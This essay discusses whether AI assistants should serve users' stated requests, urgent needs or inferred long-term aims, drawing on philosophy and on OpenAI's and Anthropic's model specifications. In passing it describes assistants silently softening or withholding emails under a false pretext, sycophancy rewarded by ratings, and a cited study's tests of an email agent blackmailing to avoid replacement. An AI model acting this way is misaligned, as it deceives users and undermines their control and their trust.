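# Urgent Needs and Long-Term Aims: What an AI Assistant Should Serve First

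## Requests, urgent needs and higher-order desires

People mostly turn to AI systems for something they want now, such as an answer, a repaired spreadsheet or a film for the evening. Many of these systems also build a profile of the person from past chats, clicks and settings, and keep it after the conversation ends. The profile can include guesses about what the person wants over months or years. Usually the immediate and long-term wants are compatible. When they conflict, the system's designers have to decide which it should serve. The choice arises in recommendation (which video or article to show next), tutoring (whether to give the answer) and general assistance by chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

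Suppose a student asks a chat assistant at 11:30 pm to fix her crashing code for a programming assignment due at midnight. Her saved profile includes the goal of learning to program unaided. The assistant could repair the code in seconds. It could also point to the faulty line, give her a hint and leave the repair to her, which would serve that goal but might make her miss the deadline.

Her *stated request* is what she explicitly asks for in this exchange, which is working code. An *urgent need* is something whose lack will soon cause serious or irreversible harm or loss, whether or not the person mentions it. Hers is to submit the assignment before midnight, provided it counts for enough that missing the deadline would seriously hurt her. The need overlaps with the request but might be met without it. If the bug can't be fixed in time, she could still upload a half-working version at 11:58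 or email the lecturer to ask for an extension.

The line in her profile is harder to classify. The system may have worked it out from her many requests for explanations in October. In that case it is an *inferred aim*, a long-term goal that a system attributes to a person from behaviour or context, without the person having stated it for this purpose. Inferred aims belong to the system's *user model*, its stored or computed picture of her goals, habits and circumstances. She may also have a *higher-order desire*, a desire about her own desires, such as wanting to be someone who wants to study. People often confuse higher-order desires with long-term goals.

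### Frankfurt's unwilling addict

The standard account of higher-order desires comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a person's will as the first-order desire that actually moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire, and a second-order volition is the stronger desire for that first-order desire to be one's will. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand it, but doesn't want it to move him to take the drug.

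The unwilling addict is the best-known figure in the paper. He wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and although he wants to act on the second desire, he takes the drug anyway. On Frankfurt's account, he can meaningfully say that the force that moved him was not his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton" addict, who never considers whether he would like to be rid of the craving, and a willing addict, who is delighted to have it. All three take the drug, so an observer who saw only that could not tell them apart.

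A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives an example closer to the student's case: "I want to want to concentrate on my work." She would have a desire of this kind if, at 11:30 pm, she wanted both to be done and to work the bug out herself, and hoped the second desire would prevail. Her profile does not establish that. Wanting to learn to program is a long-term, first-order desire. She can sincerely want to learn and feel no conflict about letting the assistant fix tonight's bug, just as someone training for a marathon can take a taxi to the airport.

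Frankfurt was explaining freedom of the will, and his account doesn't cover what a bystander should do for the addict. The higher-order desire also may not deserve to take priority. In an exercise in the notes from Pomona College, students think of someone who would be more free in acting on her first-order desires than on her second-order ones. A student who wants to want to program only because her father is an engineer might be such a person. The notes also raise the question of why one should stop at the second order, when there could be a third or a fourth.

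### Two senses of "urgent"

People call a thing urgent when time is short or when much is at stake. A cinema voucher that expires in ten minutes is urgent only in the first sense. A thirty-year-old who has never paid into a pension has a great deal at stake but no deadline, because each week of delay costs her little, even though twenty years of delay would cost her a lot. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon used "urgency" to mean the weight of a claim, and Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs doesn't involve deadlines either, but in everyday speech people tend to focus on the deadline and overlook the stakes. An urgent need, as defined above, must meet both conditions, meaning that serious or irreversible harm is coming soon.

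The student's assignment may or may not be an urgent need in this sense. If it is a weekly exercise worth one per cent of her grade, it is urgent only because the deadline is close. If it is the resit that decides whether she keeps her scholarship, she has an urgent need in the full sense. Learning to program may eventually matter more to her than either, since a degree and a job could depend on it, but it never has a deadline. She could put it off every week to meet a midnight deadline, and the harm would build up over the term even though no single week caused it.

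### Aims people state and aims systems guess

How much authority the line in her profile should have depends on how it got there. If she filled in a box in September about how the assistant should treat her, and wrote that she wanted to learn and that it should not simply hand her solutions, she made a decision in advance about her own later requests. If the software wrote the line after she had asked "why does this work?" a few times, she decided nothing, though the words could be identical. An intermediate case is that she mentioned the goal in passing, in a chat about careers. She did say it, but the system would still be inferring that it applies to a crashed program at midnight. Even with the September instruction, the assistant has to guess what she would want half an hour before a deadline, because she may never have considered that situation.

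Every assistant has to guess sometimes at what a user wants. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, gives some everyday examples. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. Someone who asks for one bug to be fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. These guesses are about what the request includes, whereas an inferred aim is a further goal that granting the request may not serve at all.

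Anthropic also discusses a case much like the student's. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, and notes that someone who asks for a piece of code might not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic says the case is different if the person has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can "reasonably infer" that dependence isn't in her interest. So a stated aim counts and an inferred one can too, although Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. The passage leaves open how Claude's response should differ when only thirty minutes are left.

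OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, distinguishes more sharply between what users say and what models infer. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 2026 revision, calls for models that understand human intentions and values as well as the specific instructions they receive. The revision also limits what models may do with that understanding. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, explains that OpenAI wants its models to keep what a user said apart from what the models inferred, and not to treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. Preferences that a model infers from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank.

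Under that rule, the student gets her fix if the system inferred the profile line. If she typed it herself as a standing instruction, she has given two conflicting explicit instructions, and a rule about derived preferences cannot settle which one to follow. KIberblick reports that in unclear or sensitive cases, OpenAI wants the model to disclose its assumption or ask, instead of deciding silently. Changing or weakening what a person asked for without telling them is a *silent override*. Giving the student a deliberately incomplete repair and letting her think it was the best available would be one example. All of this describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

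An assistant can also guess at a person's *reflective preference*, what they would choose given the relevant facts and time to think. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's example of a user who might on reflection regret sending an angry email. The model may raise the point and help the user think it over, but it may not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has already made. OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks *paternalism*, overriding or limiting a person's choice for their own good.

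### Three further cases

The student at least mentions her deadline, and her profile spells out a goal. Elsewhere the pieces lie further apart.

A bus driver with a shift at six is watching comedy clips at one in the morning. Recommenders seldom receive requests in words, so the closest thing to a request is his swipe to the next clip. He needs to sleep before he drives. His watch-later list is full of Spanish lessons he has never opened, so the platform may infer that he wants to learn Spanish. If it shows him a lesson now, it acts on that inferred aim but still keeps him awake.

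A fourteen-year-old boy asks a maths tutoring program for the answer to question 7 on a geometry sheet. He has been trying extra proofs for weeks, and the program's user model lists the advanced class as his goal. But tomorrow he sits an algebra exam that decides whether he repeats the year, and he hasn't started revising. Neither the answer nor a patient lesson on proof would help him with the exam.

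An urgent need can also appear in a request about something else. A tenant asks a chatbot to make an email to his landlord more polite. Three paragraphs into the draft, he mentions a letter from the court with a date on Thursday, which he plans to deal with after the landlord replies. He needs to answer the court by Thursday because he could lose his home if he misses the date, and a more polished email will only make his plan to wait look more sensible. The chatbot also has a saved note that he wants to write English without help. An assistant that focused on either the email's tone or his grammar would overlook the court date.

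### Where the guesses come from

Much of an assistant's default behaviour comes from people's ratings of single replies. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters mark the reply they prefer from several candidates, and training makes replies like it more likely. In the common version, developers first fit a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score *r*, so that the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a two-point lead means a chance of about 88 per cent. The developers then adjust the assistant until its replies score highly.

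The scores measure *next-turn approval*, how much a person likes a single reply. Anderson and colleagues grant that this works well where people can judge success at once, as with code that runs. They contrast it with a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. A comforting reply wins each comparison, but over several weeks the comfort can delay an honest look at the situation, and no single rating reflects that delay. High ratings can even accompany worse outcomes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, found that exchanges with more potential to disempower users received higher approval. The student will probably like a complete fix at 11:31 more than a hint, and her rating won't measure whether she can write a loop in January's exam.

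Ratings of this kind teach a system what raters tend to like, but they contain no facts about this particular student. Guesses about an individual come from records of her own behaviour, above all clicks, and from saved memory. A click shows only which desire she acted on, so Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts would leave the same log. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants models to use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. Memory is richer than a click log because it can include a sentence the person wrote about herself. But it can also include the software's paraphrase of something she half said, and unless the system stores the origin of each entry, a later reader can't tell the two apart.

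### Three views

One view is that the assistant should follow the stated request. It may voice a doubt or offer a lesson for tomorrow, but it should give the student the fix she asked for. A second view is that urgent needs come first. The assistant should then deal with the court date before the tone of the email, and with the midnight submission before any plan to learn, if missing the deadline would do serious harm. A third view is that assistants should serve what people want on reflection. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer this as an *opt-in mode*, a setting the user chooses in which the assistant may challenge or redirect the user, or withhold help, for the sake of a long-term goal.

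## The view that the stated request should govern

On this view, an assistant should work out what the person is asking for and do it. It may fill gaps with common sense, mention a risk or suggest something better. But if the student has heard the suggestion and still wants her code fixed, the assistant should fix it. Her profile can affect how the assistant explains the fix, but can't justify withholding it. Supporters accept that an assistant should refuse some requests because they would harm other people. They disagree with the other two views about requests whose risks fall mainly on the person making them.

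### Why the person asking should decide

The student knows things that the assistant doesn't. Her lecturer may refuse all late work. The bug may be in a graphics library she will never use again, or she may have written three loops by hand that afternoon and feel she has learned enough for one day. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows a user's full situation or what she will do with the answer. A saved profile helps, but even a year of chats can lack the fact that matters tonight. The student, not the assistant, also bears the consequences if she misses the deadline and loses marks because the assistant tried to teach her.

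Refusing to help can also do harm. The student might paste her code into another chatbot that fixes it without explaining anything, so she loses ten minutes and learns nothing more. How much harm a refusal does depends on where else the person can turn. If a chatbot won't discuss a tenant's letter from the court, he loses little if he can phone a solicitor, but if he can't afford one, he may get no explanation at all.

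Users can't correct a guess that the assistant keeps to itself. If the assistant tells the student that she would probably rather find the bug herself, she can reply that she cares more about passing. If it silently gives her vaguer help than it could, she sees only poor help and doesn't know that there is a guess to dispute.

Companies can also profit from their theories about what a user really wants. A video platform can describe another hour of clips as what the bus driver enjoys, and a software company can describe a subscription as an investment in the user's growth. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) describes a free-plan user who is curious about upgrading, mostly needs quick coding hints and polished emails, and is short of money. The model should tell this user that the free plan may be enough, and OpenAI counts a sales pitch as a violation. OpenAI's earlier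 announcement, *sharing the latest model spec*, likewise commits the company to avoiding models that steer users with an agenda. OpenAI also intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Somebody has to judge which time is beneficial, though, and an outsider can more easily check whether a model did what a user asked than whether an extra hour was good for her.

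This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a provider may also grant every request for the sake of revenue. People tend to like replies that give them what they asked for, whether or not the replies do them good, and they come back to products they like.

### Mill's argument and its exceptions

The classic argument against paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. Others may reason or plead with him, but they must let him go ahead if he is unmoved. Mill's reasons include two given above, that an ordinary person knows his own circumstances far better than anyone else can and that he has the greatest stake in how his life goes. Mill thought that when the public interferes in private conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong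 place. He also believed that people develop judgement by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. He was concerned with choosing how to live, which the student practises when she decides for herself how to spend the half hour, though a tutor could borrow his argument for making her find her own bug.

Mill was writing about law and social pressure, whereas a chatbot that openly declines to fix a program forces nobody to do anything, just as a friend who refuses to help with a foolish letter takes away nobody's liberty. The chatbot comes closer to what Mill opposed when it hides that it is holding back help, because the student then doesn't know to look elsewhere. A company's scruples also affect everyone who uses its models, while a friend's affect only a few people. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view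 of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Mill illustrated his exceptions with a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain and there is time to speak, the passer-by should warn him and then let him cross. This is an early version of "warn, then comply". But Mill excluded children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect fully. His argument therefore doesn't cover the fourteen-year-old with the geometry sheet, and OpenAI has additional safeguards for users under 18. The exception for excitement is harder to limit, because ordinary anger might qualify.

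### How OpenAI ranks the request

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec places a user's instructions fourth among five levels of authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system rules, the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines, which context can override without an explicit instruction. OpenAI prefers to put as many rules as it can at the lowest level, partly to avoid being paternalistic. When two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one.

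That rule affects the student who told the assistant in September not to give her solutions. If her September instruction and tonight's request both count as user instructions, tonight's request takes precedence. The earlier instruction then doesn't protect a student who wrote it because she expected to give in late at night. Supporters of the third view propose opt-in modes for people like her.

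The ranking also means that the governing request isn't always the user's. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer has set up a maths tutor for ninth-graders and told it to give hints but no answers. A pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, and OpenAI wants it to keep giving hints. The case for trusting the person who asks doesn't carry over to the developer, who doesn't know the pupil's circumstances and won't sit his exam. OpenAI expects developers who restrict users too much to lose out in an open market, but a pupil whose school chose the program can't easily switch.

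When the user is in charge, OpenAI wants the assistant to consider her long-term goals but not pursue them on its own initiative. For example, it may advise her on a quarrel with a peer, but it must never message the peer itself to settle the matter. On longer tasks, such as booking a trip, the user and the assistant agree on what it may do, and it must ask before doing more, even if doing more seems to be in her interest. OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee. It may politely object when a request seems, from the context, to go against the user's best interests, but it respects her final decision.

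In the revision of 29 October 2026, OpenAI warns against models that privately decide what someone "really" wants, and also against models that follow instructions only literally or aim at immediate approval. According to the passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, models of the second kind fail in the cases their users didn't anticipate, where users most need their abilities. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked or to a chance to think more slowly. The model may then raise these points, and the user decides. Newsroom America reports a similar limit on guessing what people want to hear. A user can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not assume she wants this just because it expects her to enjoy the result.

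### The angry email

OpenAI illustrates this passage with the angry email mentioned earlier. Suppose a man learns at 10 p.m. that a colleague has presented his work as her own. He dictates a furious email to the whole department and asks an assistant with access to his mailbox to correct the spelling and send it.

A literal assistant corrects the spelling and sends the email. An assistant that decides for itself what he really wants might soften the accusations before sending, or leave the email in the drafts folder and invent a technical fault. Either would silently override his request. Under OpenAI's approach, the assistant could tell him that forty people will receive the email, that the second paragraph calls his colleague a liar, and that it can hold the email until morning if he likes. If he says to send it now, the assistant sends it.

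The assistant that softens the message and the one that speaks up may both predict that he will regret the email by breakfast. But if he hears the prediction, he can answer it. He may have already raised the matter politely three times, or the head of department may have asked for all complaints in writing by midnight. The assistant could not have known either fact, and either might show that the prediction was wrong. OpenAI also mentions, in the same sentence, a person who recognises on reflection that a harder choice better serves her deeper commitments. On this view, the assistant could tell the student that finding the bug herself would help her in January, but it could not treat her likely agreement next week as permission to withhold the fix tonight.

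Under the October 2025 version, the man would probably get much the same reply. OpenAI already allowed the assistant to object politely and required it to respect his final decision. It also listed sending emails among the side effects that call for care, and told the assistant to prefer steps that are easy to reverse. The 2026 passage mostly adds explanation. It gives reasons for rejecting both extremes and says explicitly that a forecast of someone's decision is not the decision. Mowshowitz, who worked from a comparison of the two versions, considers them similar in philosophy and practice.

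Mowshowitz does report one change that gives the request more weight. OpenAI has moved its rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. The man could now override the rule by telling the assistant to send his emails without worrying about the consequences. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he cites an assessment from the AI model Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

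### Whether a warning is enough

The main objection to this view is that people often make requests when they are tired, misinformed or acting on impulse. Doing what they ask then serves a choice they would not have made an hour later. Supporters reply that the assistant should warn first and then comply, but the strength of that reply depends on whether the person is tired, misinformed or impulsive.

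Warning the user works best when he is misinformed. The tenant believes that the court can wait until his landlord replies. If the assistant tells him that he could lose his home by missing his court date, it corrects the mistake behind his plan. He may still want the polite email, but he will understand the risk when he asks for it.

The angry man has no such gap in his knowledge. He knows that the email is angry and who will read it, so a warning gives him mainly a pause. A rough calculation shows what then matters. Let *p* be the chance that he will regret the email, *R* the loss if he sends it and regrets it, and *L* the loss if the assistant blocks an email he was right to send. Let *c* be the small cost of a warning, and *q* the share of people who would regret sending but go ahead despite the warning. The expected losses are:

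- sending without comment: *pR*
- blocking the email: (1 − *p*)*L*
- warning, then complying: *c* + *pqR*

With the invented values *p* = 0.3, *R* = 10, *L* = 5, *c* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.8, the losses are 3, 3.5 and 2.6, so the warning does best even though four in five of the people who need it ignore it. If *p* rises to 0.6, the losses become 6, 2 and 5, and blocking does best. So a warning can be worth giving even when it usually fails, but it is a poor safeguard when regret is likely and people seldom listen. However, the assistant has to estimate *p*, and supporters of the stated request doubt that it can do this accurately. The calculation also gives no value to people making their own decisions.

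A tired person may also click through any warning, especially one she sees every day. In a related setting, OpenAI cautions against asking users to confirm trivial actions, since they could get into the habit of confirming everything. Warnings therefore have to be rare, so the assistant must predict who is likely to regret what. Even an assistant that always complies in the end thus relies on guesses about people's reflective preferences. Wrong guesses do less damage there, because a mistaken warning only delays the user by a few seconds, while a mistaken refusal can make her miss the deadline.

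OpenAI itself does not always want its model to comply after giving a warning. In one example in the October 2025 version, a user says he feels incredible after two nights without sleep and is getting closer to universal truths. He asks for the cheapest direct flights to Iceland the next day, so that he can see the Northern Lights and "connect the final dots". OpenAI wants the model to suggest rest and a talk with a mental-health professional or someone he trusts, and the sample answer lists no flights, even though he asked only for a search, which would not commit him to anything. The rule behind the example is at the root level, so he couldn't override it by insisting.

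This is close to Mill's exception for delirium, and most people would probably accept it, but it is hard to limit. The student is tired at 11:30 pm, and so is the bus driver at one in the morning. If ordinary tiredness were enough to set a request aside, few requests made late at night would count. To stay coherent, the view must reserve the exception for cases where what the person says clearly shows that he can't weigh the choice at all. Its supporters then have to accept that some tired and angry people will get exactly what they asked for and regret it.

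### Easy examples and hard ones

OpenAI's examples may give users and developers little guidance on such borderline cases. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October 2026 revision is that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers. Several considerations favour the same reply, so neither a reader nor a model can learn which should prevail when they conflict. He notes that OpenAI's five values (faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care) often conflict. In an earlier post, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, he had already listed conflicts between rules of the same level among his longer-term worries.

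The angry email is too easy an example. Nearly everyone would favour asking before sending it, because a short question takes the sender almost no effort, an email is hard to take back and anger usually fades. The example would teach more if there were strong reasons on both sides. The man might have told the assistant last week never to question his emails again. He might mention that he has had four drinks, or the email might also announce his resignation. He might confirm once and then, while the assistant is still checking the recipients, type "I'm going to regret this". OpenAI's principle that the user decides favours sending in all of these cases, but a second warning or an overnight delay is much easier to justify in some than in others. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with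 the balance it has struck, and people can answer that more usefully about hard examples.

### Training a model on a written specification

In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, trained the language model Qwen 3.6-27B on difficult cases that it had written itself. They gave the model a written specification with chapters on being safe, ethical and genuinely helpful. The model then wrote pairs of dilemmas that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action, together with a checklist for grading the replies. The researchers kept a pair only if the model's attempt at one or both dilemmas failed at least one checklist item. This excluded the sort of example that Mowshowitz complains about, where the right answer is too easy. The process produced 7,137 pairs.

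In one version of the training, the model wrote 16 replies to each dilemma with the specification in view, then learned from the best of those that satisfied the whole specification. In another, it learned by trial and error, with a reward equal to the fraction of checklist items a reply passed multiplied by the fraction of the specification's sections it satisfied. A reply that passed three of four items and satisfied seven of eight sections would score 0.75 × 0.875, or about 0.66. Both parts were needed, because when Zhang and colleagues rewarded only agreement with the specification's general principles, without the case-specific checklist, the model became more willing to carry out harmful requests, and its harm score rose from 22.6 before training to 26.7.

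The first version lowered the harm score to 14.8 and left performance on legitimate tasks almost unchanged, at 76.7 compared with 76.6 before. On a separate test, the rate of needless refusals fell from 1.2 to 0.8 per cent. The model also kept to correct answers slightly more often when users challenged them, in 86.3 per cent of cases, up from 84.2. This matters for "warn, then comply" because a warning is of little use if the model withdraws it as soon as the user objects.

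Zhang and colleagues also varied the specification. A version with only the chapter on helpfulness did little to reduce harmful compliance. When they removed that chapter and kept the rest, the model misbehaved least, but its score on legitimate tasks fell by almost ten points, to 66.8. A model trained only to avoid harm thus gets less done for people with ordinary requests.

These results are for whole specifications, so they cannot be attributed to any single principle about respecting users' choices. The tests covered harmful tool use, blackmail and similar misconduct by an email agent facing replacement, power-seeking, sycophancy, needless refusals and general ability. None of them included a competent adult who hears a warning and insists on going ahead. The method is also risky for such cases because the same model writes the dilemmas, answers them and grades the answers. Zhang and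 colleagues acknowledge that this amplifies the model's own interpretation of its specification. If the model believed that quietly softening an angry email was helpful, it could reward itself for doing so.

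## The view that urgent needs come first

On this view, an assistant should deal with an urgent need before anything else, such as raising the tenant's court date before polishing his email. Applying the view doesn't require knowing what he wants from life. Supporters can draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who ranked people's claims by urgency, and the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who ranked needs by how strongly they drive people. Neither had in mind a helper who serves one person at a time, so supporters need to adapt both arguments before applying them to a chatbot.

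### Scanlon's monument builder

Moral arguments often compare what different people stand to gain or lose. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, asks what standard such comparisons should use. He calls a standard subjective if it depends solely on the preferences of the people concerned, and objective otherwise. The question is most pressing for utilitarians, who add up everyone's welfare, but Scanlon points out that anyone who measures whether people have equal shares, or defends a system of rights, needs a standard too.

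His best-known example is a man who would go without a decent diet in order to build a monument to his god. The argument runs as follows:

1. On a subjective standard, the strength of the man's claim to help depends on how much he wants the thing in question.
2. He wants the monument more than he wants a decent diet.
3. On a subjective standard, then, his neighbours have at least as much reason to help him build as to help him eat, if both would cost them the same.
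4. But his claim to help with the monument is weaker than a claim to help in getting enough to eat.
5. So the standard that people actually use is not subjective.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, for which Scanlon relies on the reader's intuition. He allows that the man may have some claim to help with a project that means so much to him, but holds that this claim is weaker than one based on hunger, even if the man cares equally about both. The conclusion describes how people judge and leaves open whether they are right to judge that way. Scanlon admits that the reasons for using an objective standard "seem inconclusive and possibly circular". The reasoning would be circular, for instance, if someone called food urgent because people owe it to one another, and then said that they owe it because it is urgent.

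### Why a stronger wish doesn't make a stronger claim

Suppose a village has £500 to give away. One resident needs it to repair her boiler in January. Another, who is building a monument, wants it for marble and says sincerely that he would rather freeze than use local stone. If the money went to whoever wanted it most, he would get it. In *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, a review of Scanlon's collected essays, Darwall says Scanlon objected that subjective standards leave people open to being "held up" by those who have expensive tastes or attach "inordinate importance" to minor concerns. The village would in effect reward the builder for wanting so much, and residents with modest wishes would get less.

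One might reply that the builder chose his taste for marble and should live with it. The political philosopher John Rawls's assumption that people have some control over their preferences supports this kind of reply. But Darwall reports that Scanlon thought the origin of a taste seems irrelevant to the strength of the claim. A builder who grew up in the faith and can't shake it off has no better claim to the villagers' money than a recent convert.

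Scanlon (1996) gives a more general reason in *The Status of Well-Being*. He argues that a desire hardly ever gives a person a reason to act, because the reasons lie in whatever makes the thing desirable. The builder would explain his project by talking about his god and hardly mention how much he wants to build. A neighbour who doesn't believe in that god can see how devoted he is without sharing his reason for buying marble. She can still see why he should eat, because that reason doesn't depend on religious belief.

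That still doesn't explain what makes an interest urgent. Wisniewski (2011), in *Well-Being and Objectivity*, considers two explanations and finds problems with both. According to one, which appeals to nature, an interest is urgent if it protects the life and health that people need in order to want or do anything. But this requires a definition of health, and Wisniewski doubts that biology alone can provide one. A heavy drinker's liver may work just as heavy drinkers' livers usually do. To call it diseased, a doctor must compare him with some other group, and the choice of group is partly a value judgement.

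The other explanation is that urgency is a matter of convention, so an interest is urgent if a society agrees that it is. But societies are never unanimous, and Wisniewski sees no good reason for a dissenter to adopt values merely because the majority holds them. People also belong to several communities at once. The builder's congregation might rank the monument above a decent diet, while his town council would not.

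These objections matter less for clear cases than for borderline ones. Hunger and eviction would be urgent on almost any account, so a chatbot that speaks up only in such cases doesn't need a complete theory of urgency. But a company that wanted its model to treat loneliness or a missed religious festival as urgent would have to choose among the conventions of the many societies its users live in.

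### Wiggins on needs

In his essay *Claims of Need*, the philosopher David Wiggins offers a test based on harm rather than on anyone's wishes. He distinguishes needing something for a purpose from needing it absolutely, which means being unable to avoid serious harm without it. If the tenant needs a thesaurus for some purpose, he stops needing it when he gives up that purpose. If he has to answer the court to keep his home, it would be odd to ask what he needs a home for, because losing it would seriously harm him.

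Wiggins holds that what a person needs depends on how the world is and only partly on what he thinks. The tenant may not want to open the court's letter, or may misunderstand it, but he still needs to reply. A user model that records only what he says and clicks could therefore omit this need, the most important fact about his week.

Wiggins also distinguishes several features of needs. A need is graver the more harm a person would suffer without the thing, and more urgent the sooner they must have it. It is more substitutable the better the alternatives are. If the student's scholarship depends on her midnight deadline, her need for working code is grave and urgent, but it is also substitutable, because an extension would do as well.

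Philosophers disagree about how bad the harm must be. Garrett Thomson excludes impairments from which a person would eventually recover without help, yet people commonly say they need relief from a pain that will pass by morning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* also describes sceptics who doubt that needs are objective enough to be useful in moral argument. The threshold for serious harm determines how often an assistant interrupts. If a poor night's sleep counts, the assistant will warn the bus driver about every late-night comedy clip. If only death and homelessness count, a student could lose her scholarship without a warning.

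### When both aims belong to one person

In Scanlon's example, the man's neighbours decide what they owe him. Suppose instead that he asks an assistant to find the cheapest marble for his monument, and it sees from his budget that he has left himself £9 a week for food. Helping him find the marble takes nothing from other users. The monument and his diet are both his own concern, and he has put the monument first. Scanlon's argument implies that he has a weaker claim to other people's help with the monument than with food. It doesn't follow that he is wrong to prefer the monument, or that someone already willing to help him should start with food.

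Darwall reads the 1975 paper this way. He takes Scanlon to be asking which interests justify demands on other people, rather than what someone who cared about the man would want for him. Scanlon drew a similar distinction in the 1996 lecture, where he separates the viewpoints of the person whose life it is, of a benefactor such as a friend or parent, and of moral argument. Rawls measured people's shares by goods such as income, liberties and the social bases of self-respect, because he thought institutions should provide these. Two people can have equal shares by this measure even though one has a much happier and more successful life.

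Scanlon also denies that the best life to choose must be the one with the most well-being. A person who gives up a cherished ambition to help his family may make his own life worse and still have chosen well. The builder could say the same about his choice to go hungry for something he values more, and he needn't be confused about nutrition to make it.

Scanlon's argument applies directly when an AI system divides scarce help among several people. Suppose a housing charity has two caseworkers and uses a model to sort 200 messages a day. A tenant with a hearing on Thursday should come before someone who writes a long, angry message about a dripping tap. The strength of a wish is a poor guide here for the reasons Scanlon gave, and a model that sorted messages by emotional intensity would favor the people who complain most.

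### Losses that cannot wait

Supporters can answer the difficulty about a single person by looking at timing, without ranking his aims for him. Suppose the builder himself values the monument at 100 and his health at 40. If he neglects food this month, he does lasting damage that halves the value of his health, a loss of 20. If he sorts out his food first, the monument starts a week late and loses 1 per cent of its value, a loss of 1. By his own valuation, he should deal with food first.

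Let *N* and *A* be the values the builder places on the need and the aim, and let *n* and *a* be the share of each he loses by postponing it. The need should come first when *nN* > *aA*. This can hold even if he cares far more about the monument than about his health, as long as the monument loses little of its value by being postponed. Protecting his health also keeps him able to finish the monument, abandon it or take up something else.

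The assistant may be wrong about the need, since he might eat at his sister's every evening, which would explain the £9. But if a short question about food does him at most 1 unit of harm, and prevents 20 units when the danger is real, it is worth asking whenever the chance of real danger exceeds 5 per cent. Whether assistants notice such dangers is a separate question.

This argument holds only when the aim can wait. Suppose the quarry closes for good on Friday and no other stone will do. Then *a* rises to 1, and he loses 100 by postponing the monument but still loses 20 by postponing food. By his own ranking, the monument now comes first. Hunger strikers and patients who refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds are in a similar position, because meeting the need would mean giving up the aim. An assistant can make sure they know the risk, but it can't use timing as a reason to overrule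 them.

The argument also has a problem when urgent needs keep arriving. Suppose the student's aim of learning to program loses 5 per cent of its remaining value each time she puts it off. One postponement hardly matters, but after twelve in a term only about 54 per cent is left (0.95¹²). Each midnight deadline can deserve priority on the night, and she may end up worse off than if she had missed one or two. To prevent this, she or the assistant has to plan for the whole term, preferably when nothing is due.

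In an ordinary chat, the assistant can often serve both aims in one reply, as with the tenant's court date and his email, and people who put the stated request first would accept that too. The two views disagree when carrying out the request would use up the time or money that the need requires. Suppose the builder tells an assistant with access to his bank account to send his food money to the quarry, and the bank can't reverse the payment. If his request comes first, the assistant warns him and then pays. If urgent needs come first, and the quarry will still sell him the stone in the morning, the assistant has a reason to hold the payment until then, but it would have to tell him it was doing so.

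### Maslow's hierarchy

People who say "basic needs first" usually have Maslow's hierarchy in mind. In *A Theory of Human Motivation*, Maslow (1943) sorted basic needs into five groups: physiological needs such as food, then safety, love, esteem and self-actualization, which means becoming everything one can be. He ranked them by *prepotency*: a person deprived of two needs will want the more prepotent one more. Someone who lacks food, safety, love and esteem will most probably crave food above all. In the extreme case, a starving person forgets about writing poetry or buying a car and imagines Utopia as a place with plenty to eat. Once that person eats regularly, the need for safety replaces hunger as the main motive.

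Maslow complained of a serious lack of sound data, said that his theory came most directly from clinical experience, and offered it as a programme for future research. He also warned against treating emergencies as typical. When an average American said he was hungry, Maslow remarked, he was feeling appetite, and someone in real danger of starving would behave quite differently.

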